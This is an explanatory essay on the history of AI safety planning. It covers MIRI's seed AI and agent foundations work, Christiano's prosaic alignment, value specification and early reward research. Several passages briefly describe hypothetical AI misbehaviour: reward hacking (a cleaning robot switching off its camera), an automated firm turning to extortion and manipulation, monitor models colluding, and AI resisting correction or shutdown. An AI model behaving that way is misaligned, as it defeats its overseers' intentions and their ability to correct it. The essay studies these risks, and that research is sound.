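# Settled questions about AI, and the safety and governance plans that had bet on the other answer

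## When a question is settled, and when a plan depends on the answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including systems far more capable than any that exist yet. Its central technical problem, alignment, is getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. AI governance is the related work on laws, institutions and company rules. People in both fields began planning in the 2000s, long before anyone could examine the systems they were planning for, so they had to guess whether larger AI models would keep getting better, whether programs that predict text would turn into agents that act, and whether neural networks would need hand-written symbolic rules. Much of the evidence has since come in, but working out which plans it undermines is hard because planners seldom wrote down their assumptions.

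### The machine-learning terms

Almost all of these AI systems are some kind of neural network, a very large collection of simple numerical units ("neurons") arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. Every connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. People don't set the weights by hand. Instead, a training algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions. The difference matters for planning because developers have to find out after training what a network has learned, and they are still not very good at it.

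A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its first and broadest stage of training, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements of outputs, usually through a second model trained to predict those judgements. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can supply the score.

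Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it runs. A model can use more of it on a hard problem by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models improved over the past decade largely through bigger training runs, but since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from later-stage training and extra inference compute.

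An agent is an AI system that takes many actions towards a goal, with little human input between them. Most of today's agents combine a language model with "scaffolding", ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly and gives it access to a memory, a web browser or a whole computer. The model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next. The same model can be used for a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

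### Calling a question settled

People like to call the arguments they have won "settled", so the word needs a strict test. First, the rival answers must have predicted different observations. Someone who expects AI progress to stall in ten years and someone who expects it never to stall will both predict a better model next spring, so even a very impressive one won't show which of them is right.

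The prediction must also predate the result. Philosophers of science have debated this condition since the nineteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Karl Popper wanted confirmations to count only when they came from risky predictions, because he had seen how easily the followers of Marx and Freud adjusted their theories to fit whatever happened. In Patrick Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them back and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred beforehand, gets the first 99 right, and also has heads for the hundredth. Their sequences are identical and match all 99 tosses so far, yet almost anyone would rather bet with the second person,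 who seems to have a method.

Some good philosophers have disputed that evidence supports a hypothesis more when the hypothesis came first. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were fit to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that the date itself adds nothing, because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground, which provides the extra support. Colin Howson offered a counterexample to the stricter view that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Suppose you draw a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and then propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the share you drew. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data support it very well. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) goes further and defends an advantage for theories that fit facts already known.

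For forecasts about AI, Keynes's version is strong enough to justify the condition. Howson's urn example works because the statistics of drawing tickets are beyond dispute. Nobody has a model of AI progress that secure, and most of the forecasts are written in prose, which can be reinterpreted to fit the outcome. A dated statement records what its author claimed before there was any reason to reword it. An explanation given after the event may still be correct, but it can't be scored as a forecast.

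Finally, the losing side's own stated criteria count. If a sceptic wrote in 2015 that a machine would have to do a particular thing before the sceptic conceded, then that is the thing to check, even if the other side prefers a different test. The sceptic also cannot substitute a harder task once a machine has done the first one. Popper called that sort of repair "ad hoc", meaning a hypothesis introduced to explain one difficulty, with no independent way of testing it. Imre Lakatos, building on Popper, allowed researchers to protect the core of a programme by amending the claims around it, as long as the amendments kept predicting new facts. That seems the right standard for defenders of a losing answer, since an amendment that looks suspect can still be right. Wolfgang Pauli's neutrino looked to some like a patch on a theory in trouble, but experimenters detected it in 1956.

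A question is settled when it passes on all three counts and the evidence is clearly on one side. It is partly settled when the evidence answers only part of it, for instance for the range of model sizes that people have built. It is disputed when the observations have been made but informed people still interpret them differently, most often because they never agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence. Some answers also reverse. Most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s and accepted it in the 1960s, so a question is always settled as of a particular date.

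People who turn out to be right about a question tend to overestimate how much its answer decides. In *What just happened?*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with being right on two large questions: that AI would advance more gradually than others feared, and that developers could get close to general AI without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Ngo then complains that people took these successes as evidence for the strategy of OpenAI, the company Christiano had joined, which was a separate matter. A plan can also be right about one question and still fail because of another. In *The Crux List*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected a long list of questions whose answers could change someone's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and wrote, "There is no compact central disagreement".

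### What a plan rests on

Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and others at RAND, a nonprofit research institution in California, developed a method for finding the beliefs a plan depends on. They did this for the US Army, which had planned for a world that no longer existed. The method starts from a finished plan and works backwards to its assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. An assumption is important if its negation would lead to significant changes in those plans or operations. The Army cared a great deal about fighting alongside allies, but its plans would have stayed the same without them, so the assumption that it would have allies was unimportant in this sense.

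Dewar's follow-up book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), replaces the term "important" with the better "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would break it. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar's example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable for a first date, but probably solid for a spouse's birthday. The assumption that the guest eats seafood may be just as load-bearing, and the planner may never have thought of it. RAND's summary of the book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

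The Army project shows that a plan can depend on assumptions its documents never state. The team went through a draft of future doctrine, interviewed its drafters and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated in the documents. Among the examples the team printed, only unstated assumptions were arguably important. To find out what might break the assumptions, the team asked 16 people at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army was now for. Their questions showed where they thought the plan might fail. An AI safety researcher who had been away from the field since 2005 would need a similar list of questions.

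Planners can do three things about a load-bearing assumption that might fail. They can shape events to make it hold, as a driver does by taking an unreliable car to the garage. They can hedge by preparing now for its failure, as the same driver does by asking today to borrow a neighbour's car on Friday if needed. They can also set signposts, which are events or thresholds that would clearly show the assumption weakening.

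Clear signposts are hard to find. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would go on acting as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues could not name any single event that would show the United Nations taking over. Neither one peacekeeping mission nor three out of four would be enough. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found a clearer signpost. It was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that made sense only if gas prices held up. Prices might fall if European governments dropped an informal agreement that limited Soviet supplies to 35% of their market. Shell's planners asked who would lead a Soviet opening to the West, and their short list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser.

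AI companies now publish plans that could be examined in this way. In 2025, twelve of them issued or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such documents partly on whether they set out the assumptions they need. One framework received 50% on that criterion because it acknowledged that its safety arguments required many assumptions without specifying exactly what they were. The evaluators suggested a few, including that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer, and that a model used to monitor another will not collude with it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds a similar weakness across the industry. Companies have rules for their own decisions to deploy a model, but they lack external indicators to watch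 for and changes of course agreed in advance, so they risk paralysis or improvisation in a crisis. Some documents are more explicit. For example, *Have we already lost?* sets out a 2024 safety plan along with its key assumptions.

### When the assumption fails

When a plan's assumption turns out to be false, some supporters abandon the plan, while others continue with a smaller claim or a smaller staff. They can also keep the same activities for different reasons. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents, is an example. Ngo thinks people on both sides of the argument had valued understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build safe AI from scratch. He is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people will build without it.

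A new justification of this kind deserves the same suspicion as a patched theory, because people's salaries and reputations also depend on the work continuing. A fair check is whether someone who had never heard the old reason would choose this work because of the new one.

Some rejected plans later prove useful. Dewar and colleagues recall that the Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare in the 1920s, and that it continued only because of a few officers' political skill. The Army was glad of that work twenty years later.

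Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a plan has a 30% chance of success if answer A is true and a 2% chance if answer B is true. If *p* is the probability of B, the plan's overall chance of success is 30 − 28*p* per cent. When A and B are equally likely, that is 16%. If new evidence makes B 90% likely, the chance of success falls to 4.8%, a 70% drop, even though nobody has found a mistake in the plan.

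Whether to abandon the old plan, which needs A, depends on the alternatives. A rival plan might have a 5% chance of working under A and 10% under B. If A and B are equally likely, the rival's overall chance is 7.5%, less than half the old plan's. If B is 90% likely, the rival's chance is 9.5%, about twice the old plan's. The two plans are equally good when B is about 76% likely, so someone who thought B was 60% or 70% likely would still have been right to choose the old plan.

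Past the crossing, the rival should get most of the effort, but probably not all of it. If both plans go ahead, and their chances of success are independent given the true answer, the chance that at least one works is about 14%, compared with 9.5% for the rival alone. This holds only if the old plan leaves the rival enough people and money to do its work. It often can, because the first few people on a neglected problem tend to get more done than the thousandth on a crowded one, and a small group can preserve the knowledge in case A turns out to be true.

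The new odds do change what those people should work on, though. At even odds, raising the 2% to 5% would have added 1.5 points to the plan's value. With B at 90%, the same improvement adds 2.7 points, while raising the 30% to 33% adds only 0.3. So people with a plan on the losing side may do best to look for parts of it that would still help if B is true, and anyone who honestly re-justifies such a plan is claiming to have found some.

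With the same numbers, a planner who faced even odds and took the 16% plan over the 7.5% one chose correctly, even though B turned out to be true. It is also a mistake to assume that the outcome must have been foreseeable. The Army's planning once assumed that large forces would be stationed in Europe. That could have ended because Europe was overrun, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, or American voters demanded a withdrawal. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues admit would not have looked like the most plausible possibility.

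An unlucky bet is therefore different from a bad one. A bet was bad if the odds were poor on the evidence available at the time, or if the planner never asked what the odds were. Bad bets sometimes succeed. In 1987 RAND's analysts noticed that a proposed Army doctrine relied on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, which Dewar calls "reasonable, but not foreordained". The Army rewrote the doctrine to address this, and the lead held anyway. If nobody had noticed the assumption, the doctrine would have looked just as good in retrospect. The 1993 study acknowledges that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. AI has had only one history, so the evidence for judging bets about it is the written record of what people said they expected, how confident they were, and whether they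 had prepared for being wrong.

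## 2000–2016: Would general AI be designed from first principles?

General AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, was a distant prospect in 2000, and the few people who worried about its safety had to imagine how someone would build it. Many of them pictured a small team working out what thinking consists of and then writing a program to do it. Instead, the closest things to general AI in 2026 are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data.

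### The seed

In a mailing-list message of 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it ran out of hardware or could invent more. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. His *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) treated seed AI as the method for reaching smarter-than-human intelligence. MIRI recounts that its founders at first wanted to reach it as soon as possible, because they assumed that a smarter mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

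The people who wrote the seed would know how it thought. In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky's first milestone was to have parts that worked in isolation, and the second was to have them work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The team would decide beforehand exactly how that thought should go and set up the machinery to carry it out. They would also design the seed's goals, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) Yudkowsky tried to describe an architecture that would make those goals benevolent. In another mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10% and benevolence 10%.

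The picture also suggested a mind with separate parts for its goal, its model of the world, and its procedure for choosing actions, each of which an engineer could inspect.

This work was more than a search for one elegant algorithm. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, attacked that search as "physics envy" and described intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent parts. He thought designers would probably have to tidy up the human arrangement, but that they should do it nervously, in case they left out something important. The seed would therefore be complicated, and "clean" only in the sense that somebody had planned it.

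### Why people believed it

Yudkowsky's best argument was that human designers have foresight, which evolution lacks. Evolution can't build a component just because it will be useful later, so it reached general intelligence only after accumulating a lot of machinery for other purposes. A human designer can plan several components at once and fit them to each other. An AI could therefore start out as a primitive but complete mind and help build itself from then on.

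The neural networks of the time didn't look like a rival to AI designed from first principles. Yudkowsky joked that people who likened the networks' architecture to the human brain's should have claimed an earthworm's instead, and that even this would have been false. He did allow that one could train a network on any problem whose gradient was shallow enough "relative to available computing power". That condition turned out to matter a great deal, because more problems met it as computing power grew.

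There was also a safety argument, which has held up better. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Testing a simulated board would not have revealed this trick. A system smarter than its makers could find much stranger ones, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why it would behave well, in addition to testing.

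This is a reason to want a designed AI, but it is not evidence that people will build one. Those who plan to build it themselves can easily confuse the two.

The rival expectation was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain finely enough to copy its structure and then running the copy as software. Engineers would need to know how neurons behave but not what they jointly compute, so an emulation could be built without a theory of intelligence. The approach appealed to people worried about alignment because the copy would start with a human's values, and nobody would have to write them down. The forecast would be right only if scanners, models of neurons and hardware were all ready before anyone reached general AI by another route.

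### MIRI's agenda

By 2014 MIRI was doing mathematical research. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, along with six supporting papers. In 2016 the institute named this line of work "agent foundations". Much of it concerns what would count as good reasoning and good decisions for a machine that is part of the world it reasons about.

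Decision theory is one example. The usual way to make a good decision is to work out what would happen after each available action and choose the action with the best result. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so the theory has to define what "would happen" if the program took a different one. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against a perfect copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defecting, but the copy will certainly make the same move, so both would do better if the program cooperated. A satisfactory theory has to account for that logical link. It also has to define what counts as a copy, including whether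 a program qualifies if it is written in a different language or makes the same move only 98% of the time. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made a start with programs that read each other's source code. Some of these cooperated based on what they could prove about their opponent, without letting other programs exploit them.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what you already know. You might know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes, and still not know which chute because you haven't worked it through. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, since it assumes that anyone who knows the mechanism knows the outcome. Any real AI would face it almost constantly. In 2016 MIRI's researchers solved part of the problem with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that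 no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

The problem of self-trust shows most clearly why researchers wanted solutions. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably specify a first system, which would then create or become a superintelligence. The outcome would depend on how well the first system checked its successor.

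Suppose the first AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms *T*, that the action is safe, and it is to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't list everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. So it has to argue in general terms that the successor will do something only if *T* proves it safe, and that whatever *T* proves safe really is safe.

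The last step fails because of Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If □φ means "*T* proves φ", the first AI needs *T* to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe". But by Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* also proves φ. So an AI that could trust its own proofs in this general way could prove any action safe, including a disastrous one. It might give its successor weaker axioms that *T* can prove sound, but the successor would have to weaken them again for its own successor, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

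Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in toy models. A full solution would have been a rule for approving successors that designers could install in the seed and verify once, while the system was still simple enough to check. The rule would require an AI that has axioms and consults them before changing itself. Developers don't give language models axioms. A language model learns both its knowledge and its way of making decisions in training, and the two are mixed together in the same weights.

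### What changed minds

From 2012, better hardware let researchers train much deeper neural networks. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the results from image recognition to human-level play in most Atari games, and then to the defeat of a Go champion. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat that champion, Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Programmers had tried for decades, without much success, to write down what makes a Go position good. AlphaGo's networks learned it from human games and from playing against themselves.

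AlphaGo was evidence against the idea that people would have to understand a skill before a machine could have it, but it wasn't decisive. It played only one game, whose goal can be stated in a sentence, and it used its networks inside a search procedure that people had written. Someone who expected general AI to be designed could still reasonably treat trained networks as good components for it.

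Even at DeepMind, few people concluded that general AI now mainly required larger networks. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that a team there worked for a time on Gaia, a huge virtual world where agents were supposed to become intelligent by repeating parts of evolution, such as hunting and eating each other. In 2019, Jan Leike told the company's safety team that general AI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at the company sympathised with this view except its co-founder Shane Legg.

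GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was much harder to reconcile with the seed AI view, which held that generality would come from combining the right subsystems correctly. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict text. Given a description of a task or a few examples, the same network could add numbers, summarise an article, answer questions or write a poem. Burden and colleagues regard models of this kind as the first to approach general-purpose systems. OpenAI's researchers had designed the network's layout and the training process, but they hadn't built separate parts for addition or poetry.

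The question passes the tests for being settled. The rival answers led to different predictions, which were made in advance, and the systems that later became more general were trained ones. The losing side has largely conceded. MIRI wrote in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff more pessimistic about how few further algorithmic advances a world-destroying AI might require, possibly none. A later reversal is still possible if trained systems doing AI research design a successor whose workings people can understand. The evidence also does not show that anyone can make a trained network safe without the theory MIRI wanted.

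### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016, eight months after the Go match, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should give most of their attention to what he called prosaic AI, meaning general AI built with known kinds of methods and no fundamentally new understanding of how intelligence works. He thought people would most likely train it with reinforcement learning, and he worried that this would produce systems that are good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. An automated company trained to maximise profit, for example, might outcompete human firms at making widgets, but also at lobbying, extortion and manipulation, and its shareholders would have no ready way to make it serve their broader interests.

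Christiano was arguing against two camps. One held that no meaningful work was possible until researchers knew more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano answered that if prosaic AI was plausible, they might already know. Not knowing the details would also matter less than it seemed to. If the eventual design is one of four equally likely candidates, a researcher who picks one has a one-in-four chance of being right, so knowing the answer in advance could make the work at most four times as productive.

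The other camp, which was strong at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible and that the only good route was to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano didn't think anyone could be confident of this, because it is a claim about every possible approach, including those nobody has tried. But he thought that if it were true, people badly needed to know, because safety researchers could not catch up later and the world would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

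Ngo points out that either camp's reasoning could lead people to build general AI themselves. People who think the danger can't be studied until the system exists have a reason to make one, while those who think only a well-understood AI can be safe have a reason to build theirs before anyone else does.

Christiano deserves credit for his argument about where alignment work would be most useful, more than for his forecast, which only put the chance of prosaic general AI at more than 10%. He argued that prosaic AI was most likely if general AI came soon, and guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if general AI came within 15 years. That was a good argument in 2016, and it would still have been one if deep learning had stalled in 2018.

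### Which plans needed the losing answer

A plan to write a safe seed AI depended completely on general AI being designed from first principles. So did the plan to reach brain emulation first, for a slightly different reason. That plan could still work if general AI was hard to design, but not if general AI arrived early by a route that needed neither design nor brain scans.

MIRI's 2014 agenda is a less obvious case. Soares and Fallenstein warned that people might build powerful systems long before having the tools to use them safely. They didn't predict that general AI would be designed, and they tried to choose problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise. One was corrigibility, the problem of making an AI that doesn't resist correction or shutdown, which applies to a trained network as much as to a hand-written program. Their plan depended on the theory being ready in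 time, in a form that the eventual builders could use. An engineer writing a seed AI could have used it directly, but it is much less clear how an engineer training a network would use it.

MIRI hedged four months after the Go match, announcing in *New paper* (2016) that about half its research time would go to a second agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems. Prosaic alignment did not depend on general AI being designed from first principles, so it needed no hedge.

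Then in 2017 MIRI's leaders made a new and larger bet the other way. They began a mostly private programme to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align and that, in Soares's words, "did not rely on routing through gradient-descent-style machine learning" (gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting a network's weights). Deep learning was well ahead by then, but they believed that aligning a trained network was close to hopeless, so a long shot at replacing trained networks could still be their best chance. The plan's main weakness was time, because the new kind of AI would have had to catch up with a method that was already attracting most of the field's money and talent.

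### MIRI's own accounts

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. One reason he gives is that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. He doesn't mention GPT-3, which had come out that summer. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new. The institute spent a little over $7.4 million that year.

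MIRI gave up its 2017 programme but continued to work on agent foundations, although people sometimes mistakenly cite this as the end of that work. Its researchers were still publishing in the older tradition in 2020, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be wrong. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

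MIRI later made a bigger change. Its *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) gives public communication and policy as the new top priority, because the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become more hopeful about international agreements. Its stated objective became to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Christiano had said something close to this would follow if prosaic alignment proved infeasible. MIRI hasn't proved that it is, but its leaders judged infeasibility likely enough to act on, and most of its researchers expected general AI within ten years in a late 2023 poll.

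Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote to MIRI's 2024 update, writing that she thought research was still the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. A reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and that this was too small a sample to show the problem was hopeless. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether and seemed stuck until Einstein.

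Emulation reappears in the same update. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt technical alignment. They thought people should instead enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares also thought that regulators would find emulation easier to judge than a newly invented mind, because the risks are lower and it is clearer what success would be. These are decent reasons, but the plan now depends on governments stopping the development of other general AI, where before it depended on emulation being developed first.

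### Was agent foundations ever meant as a design?

Defenders of agent foundations say critics have misread its purpose. They say the research was meant to remove confusion, and nobody planned to put its theorems directly into an AI. Ngo recalls that in 2015 Soares described the work as a search for the parts of the problem that people couldn't solve even if the problem were much easier.

The agenda supports them up to a point. Soares and Fallenstein compare their work with Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a machine could play chess by searching a tree of moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but Shannon's description made clear what a practical program would be approximating. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. Poe was intelligent, but he lacked a concept that engineering skill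 could not have replaced.

But the claims at the time were often stronger than this. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a post for the Future of Life Institute, describes the agenda's problems as ones that "must be solved" to build reliably aligned AI. Shannon's idea was also useful because chess programs actually searched trees, but an idealisation can be clear without describing anything people build. Formal descriptions of ideal reasoners existed well before 2014, and critics complained that they could find no case of anyone using a complete one to predict or fix a fault in a working AI system.

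In 2026, Ngo tried to close that gap by arguing for using the theory on ordinary neural networks. He thinks Christiano overlooked this combination because Christiano saw building an AI and aligning it as two successive steps, when developers can work on alignment throughout training. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" obscured this option because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI, as Christiano intended, or aligning AI prosaically. Ngo thinks this ambiguity helped spread the confusion.

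The case for agent foundations used to depend on who designed the AI. It now depends on whether trained networks contain anything that a theory of agents describes well, such as stable goals or a consistent way of making decisions, and whether a researcher could use the theory to find it. That is an empirical question, and a convincing answer would be a case where someone used the theory to find a fault in a real model that testing had missed.

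One of the 2014 arguments doesn't depend on such a result. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it would be risky to delegate a crucial task to machines before understanding exactly what it was, and they ranked alignment high among the tasks people couldn't safely hand over. Ngo reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has been pushing hard to automate alignment research. Its researchers have no axioms to start from, and they face the seed AI's old problem of how to trust work on a successor that may be smarter than whoever checks it.

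## 2014–2023: Would people have to write down what machines should value?

An AI could reason flawlessly and still pursue something terrible, so one of the main parts of MIRI's 2014 agenda was about what the machine should aim for. Soares and Fallenstein called this part value specification, the task of producing a usable function that separates the outcomes people want from those they don't. For about a decade, many researchers expected it to be one of the hardest parts of alignment. Then language models learned a great deal of ordinary human judgement from text, and people began arguing about what the hard part had been.

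### The genie and the broom

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is in a burning building and you can't go in to rescue her. You have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes some futures more likely than others. It doesn't accept instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from an upstairs window and broken her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but you would also have to specify how much her health, her state of mind and the family dog's life matter. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality.

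The claim behind the story is that value is complex, meaning that what people care about doesn't follow from any short formula such as "maximise happiness". A related claim is that value is fragile. If a formula leaves out one element, such as respect for freedom, the result could be worth almost nothing.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why leaving something out of an AI's goal does so much damage. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, and then building an AI to bring about as many as possible. If the AI has an amount *M* of material and each smiling figure uses *s* of it, it can make *M*/*s* figures. The goal doesn't mention size, so the AI gets the highest count by making *s* as small as the recogniser will accept, producing a vast number of tiny smiling dolls. Hibbard later acknowledged the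 flaw.

Soares used a friendlier example in a 2017 talk at Google. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares imagined the broom running a program that scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full and picks the action with the highest expected score. The score omits everything else Mickey cares about, including a dry floor. It also never gives the broom a reason to stop, because even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that to 99.95%.

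### A learner with a hand-written reward

These stories assume a machine whose goal is separate from its intelligence. Researchers at the time described reinforcement learning in the same way. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a number *R*(*s*, *a*), and learns to choose actions that maximize the expected total of those numbers. In an Atari game, *R* is the change in the score. For anything else, a programmer has to write *R*. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard defended reinforcement learning as a general framework for AI because it separates a system's motives from its means of achieving them. He named Eric Baum, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as others who used it.

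If general AI turned out to be this kind of learner, it would start with no knowledge of people, and *R* would be the main way to tell it what they wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discussed programming an AI to want what humans want before it became too powerful to control, and said the obstacle was that human wants are hard to specify. Taylor et al. (2016), in MIRI's agenda on machine learning, observed that naive formal objectives usually turn out to reward unintended behaviour.

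Hardly anyone working on the problem in 2015 proposed writing out human values by hand, though. In *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, the philosopher calls that "a task beyond hopeless". Bostrom wanted an AI that used its own intelligence to learn what people value, and was fairly optimistic that someone could build one. Soares likewise drew an analogy to recognizing cats in a video, where nobody can write a rule that works but people can build a system that learns to do it.

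So the open question was whether a machine could learn values well enough, and from what. Soares thought learning from labelled examples would have several problems. Suppose programmers train a system to make diamond, and label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a theory of physics with only protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no carbon atoms and lose track of its goal. A system might also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, and value anything human-shaped that claims to be happy. A careful system would ask about cases its examples left open, but it wouldn't know which questions mattered. In Soares's example, the system spends a week asking about wind patterns and another on elevation, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest.

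### Research on better rewards

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned these worries into experiments that ordinary machine-learning researchers could run. They expected reinforcement learning and more autonomous agents to make accidents more likely. In their running example, an office-cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or switch off its camera because its reward depends on seeing no mess. The second failure is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The other three problems were supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar surroundings.

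A designer can penalise breaking one vase but can't list everything in the office. The general remedy was to penalise change itself:

*R*′(*s*) = *R*(*s*) − λ·*d*(*s*, *s*₀)

Here *d* measures how far the current state *s* is from the starting state *s*₀, and λ sets how much that distance matters. Amodei and colleagues point out that this agent would resist all change, including changes made by people in the office. A better version replaces *s*₀ with the state the world would have reached if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, and the choice of *d* can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

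They also considered penalising influence, so that the robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it meant no harm. One existing measure, empowerment, is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A penalty on influence might also encourage the robot to smash the vase now, because doing so removes its ability to smash it later.

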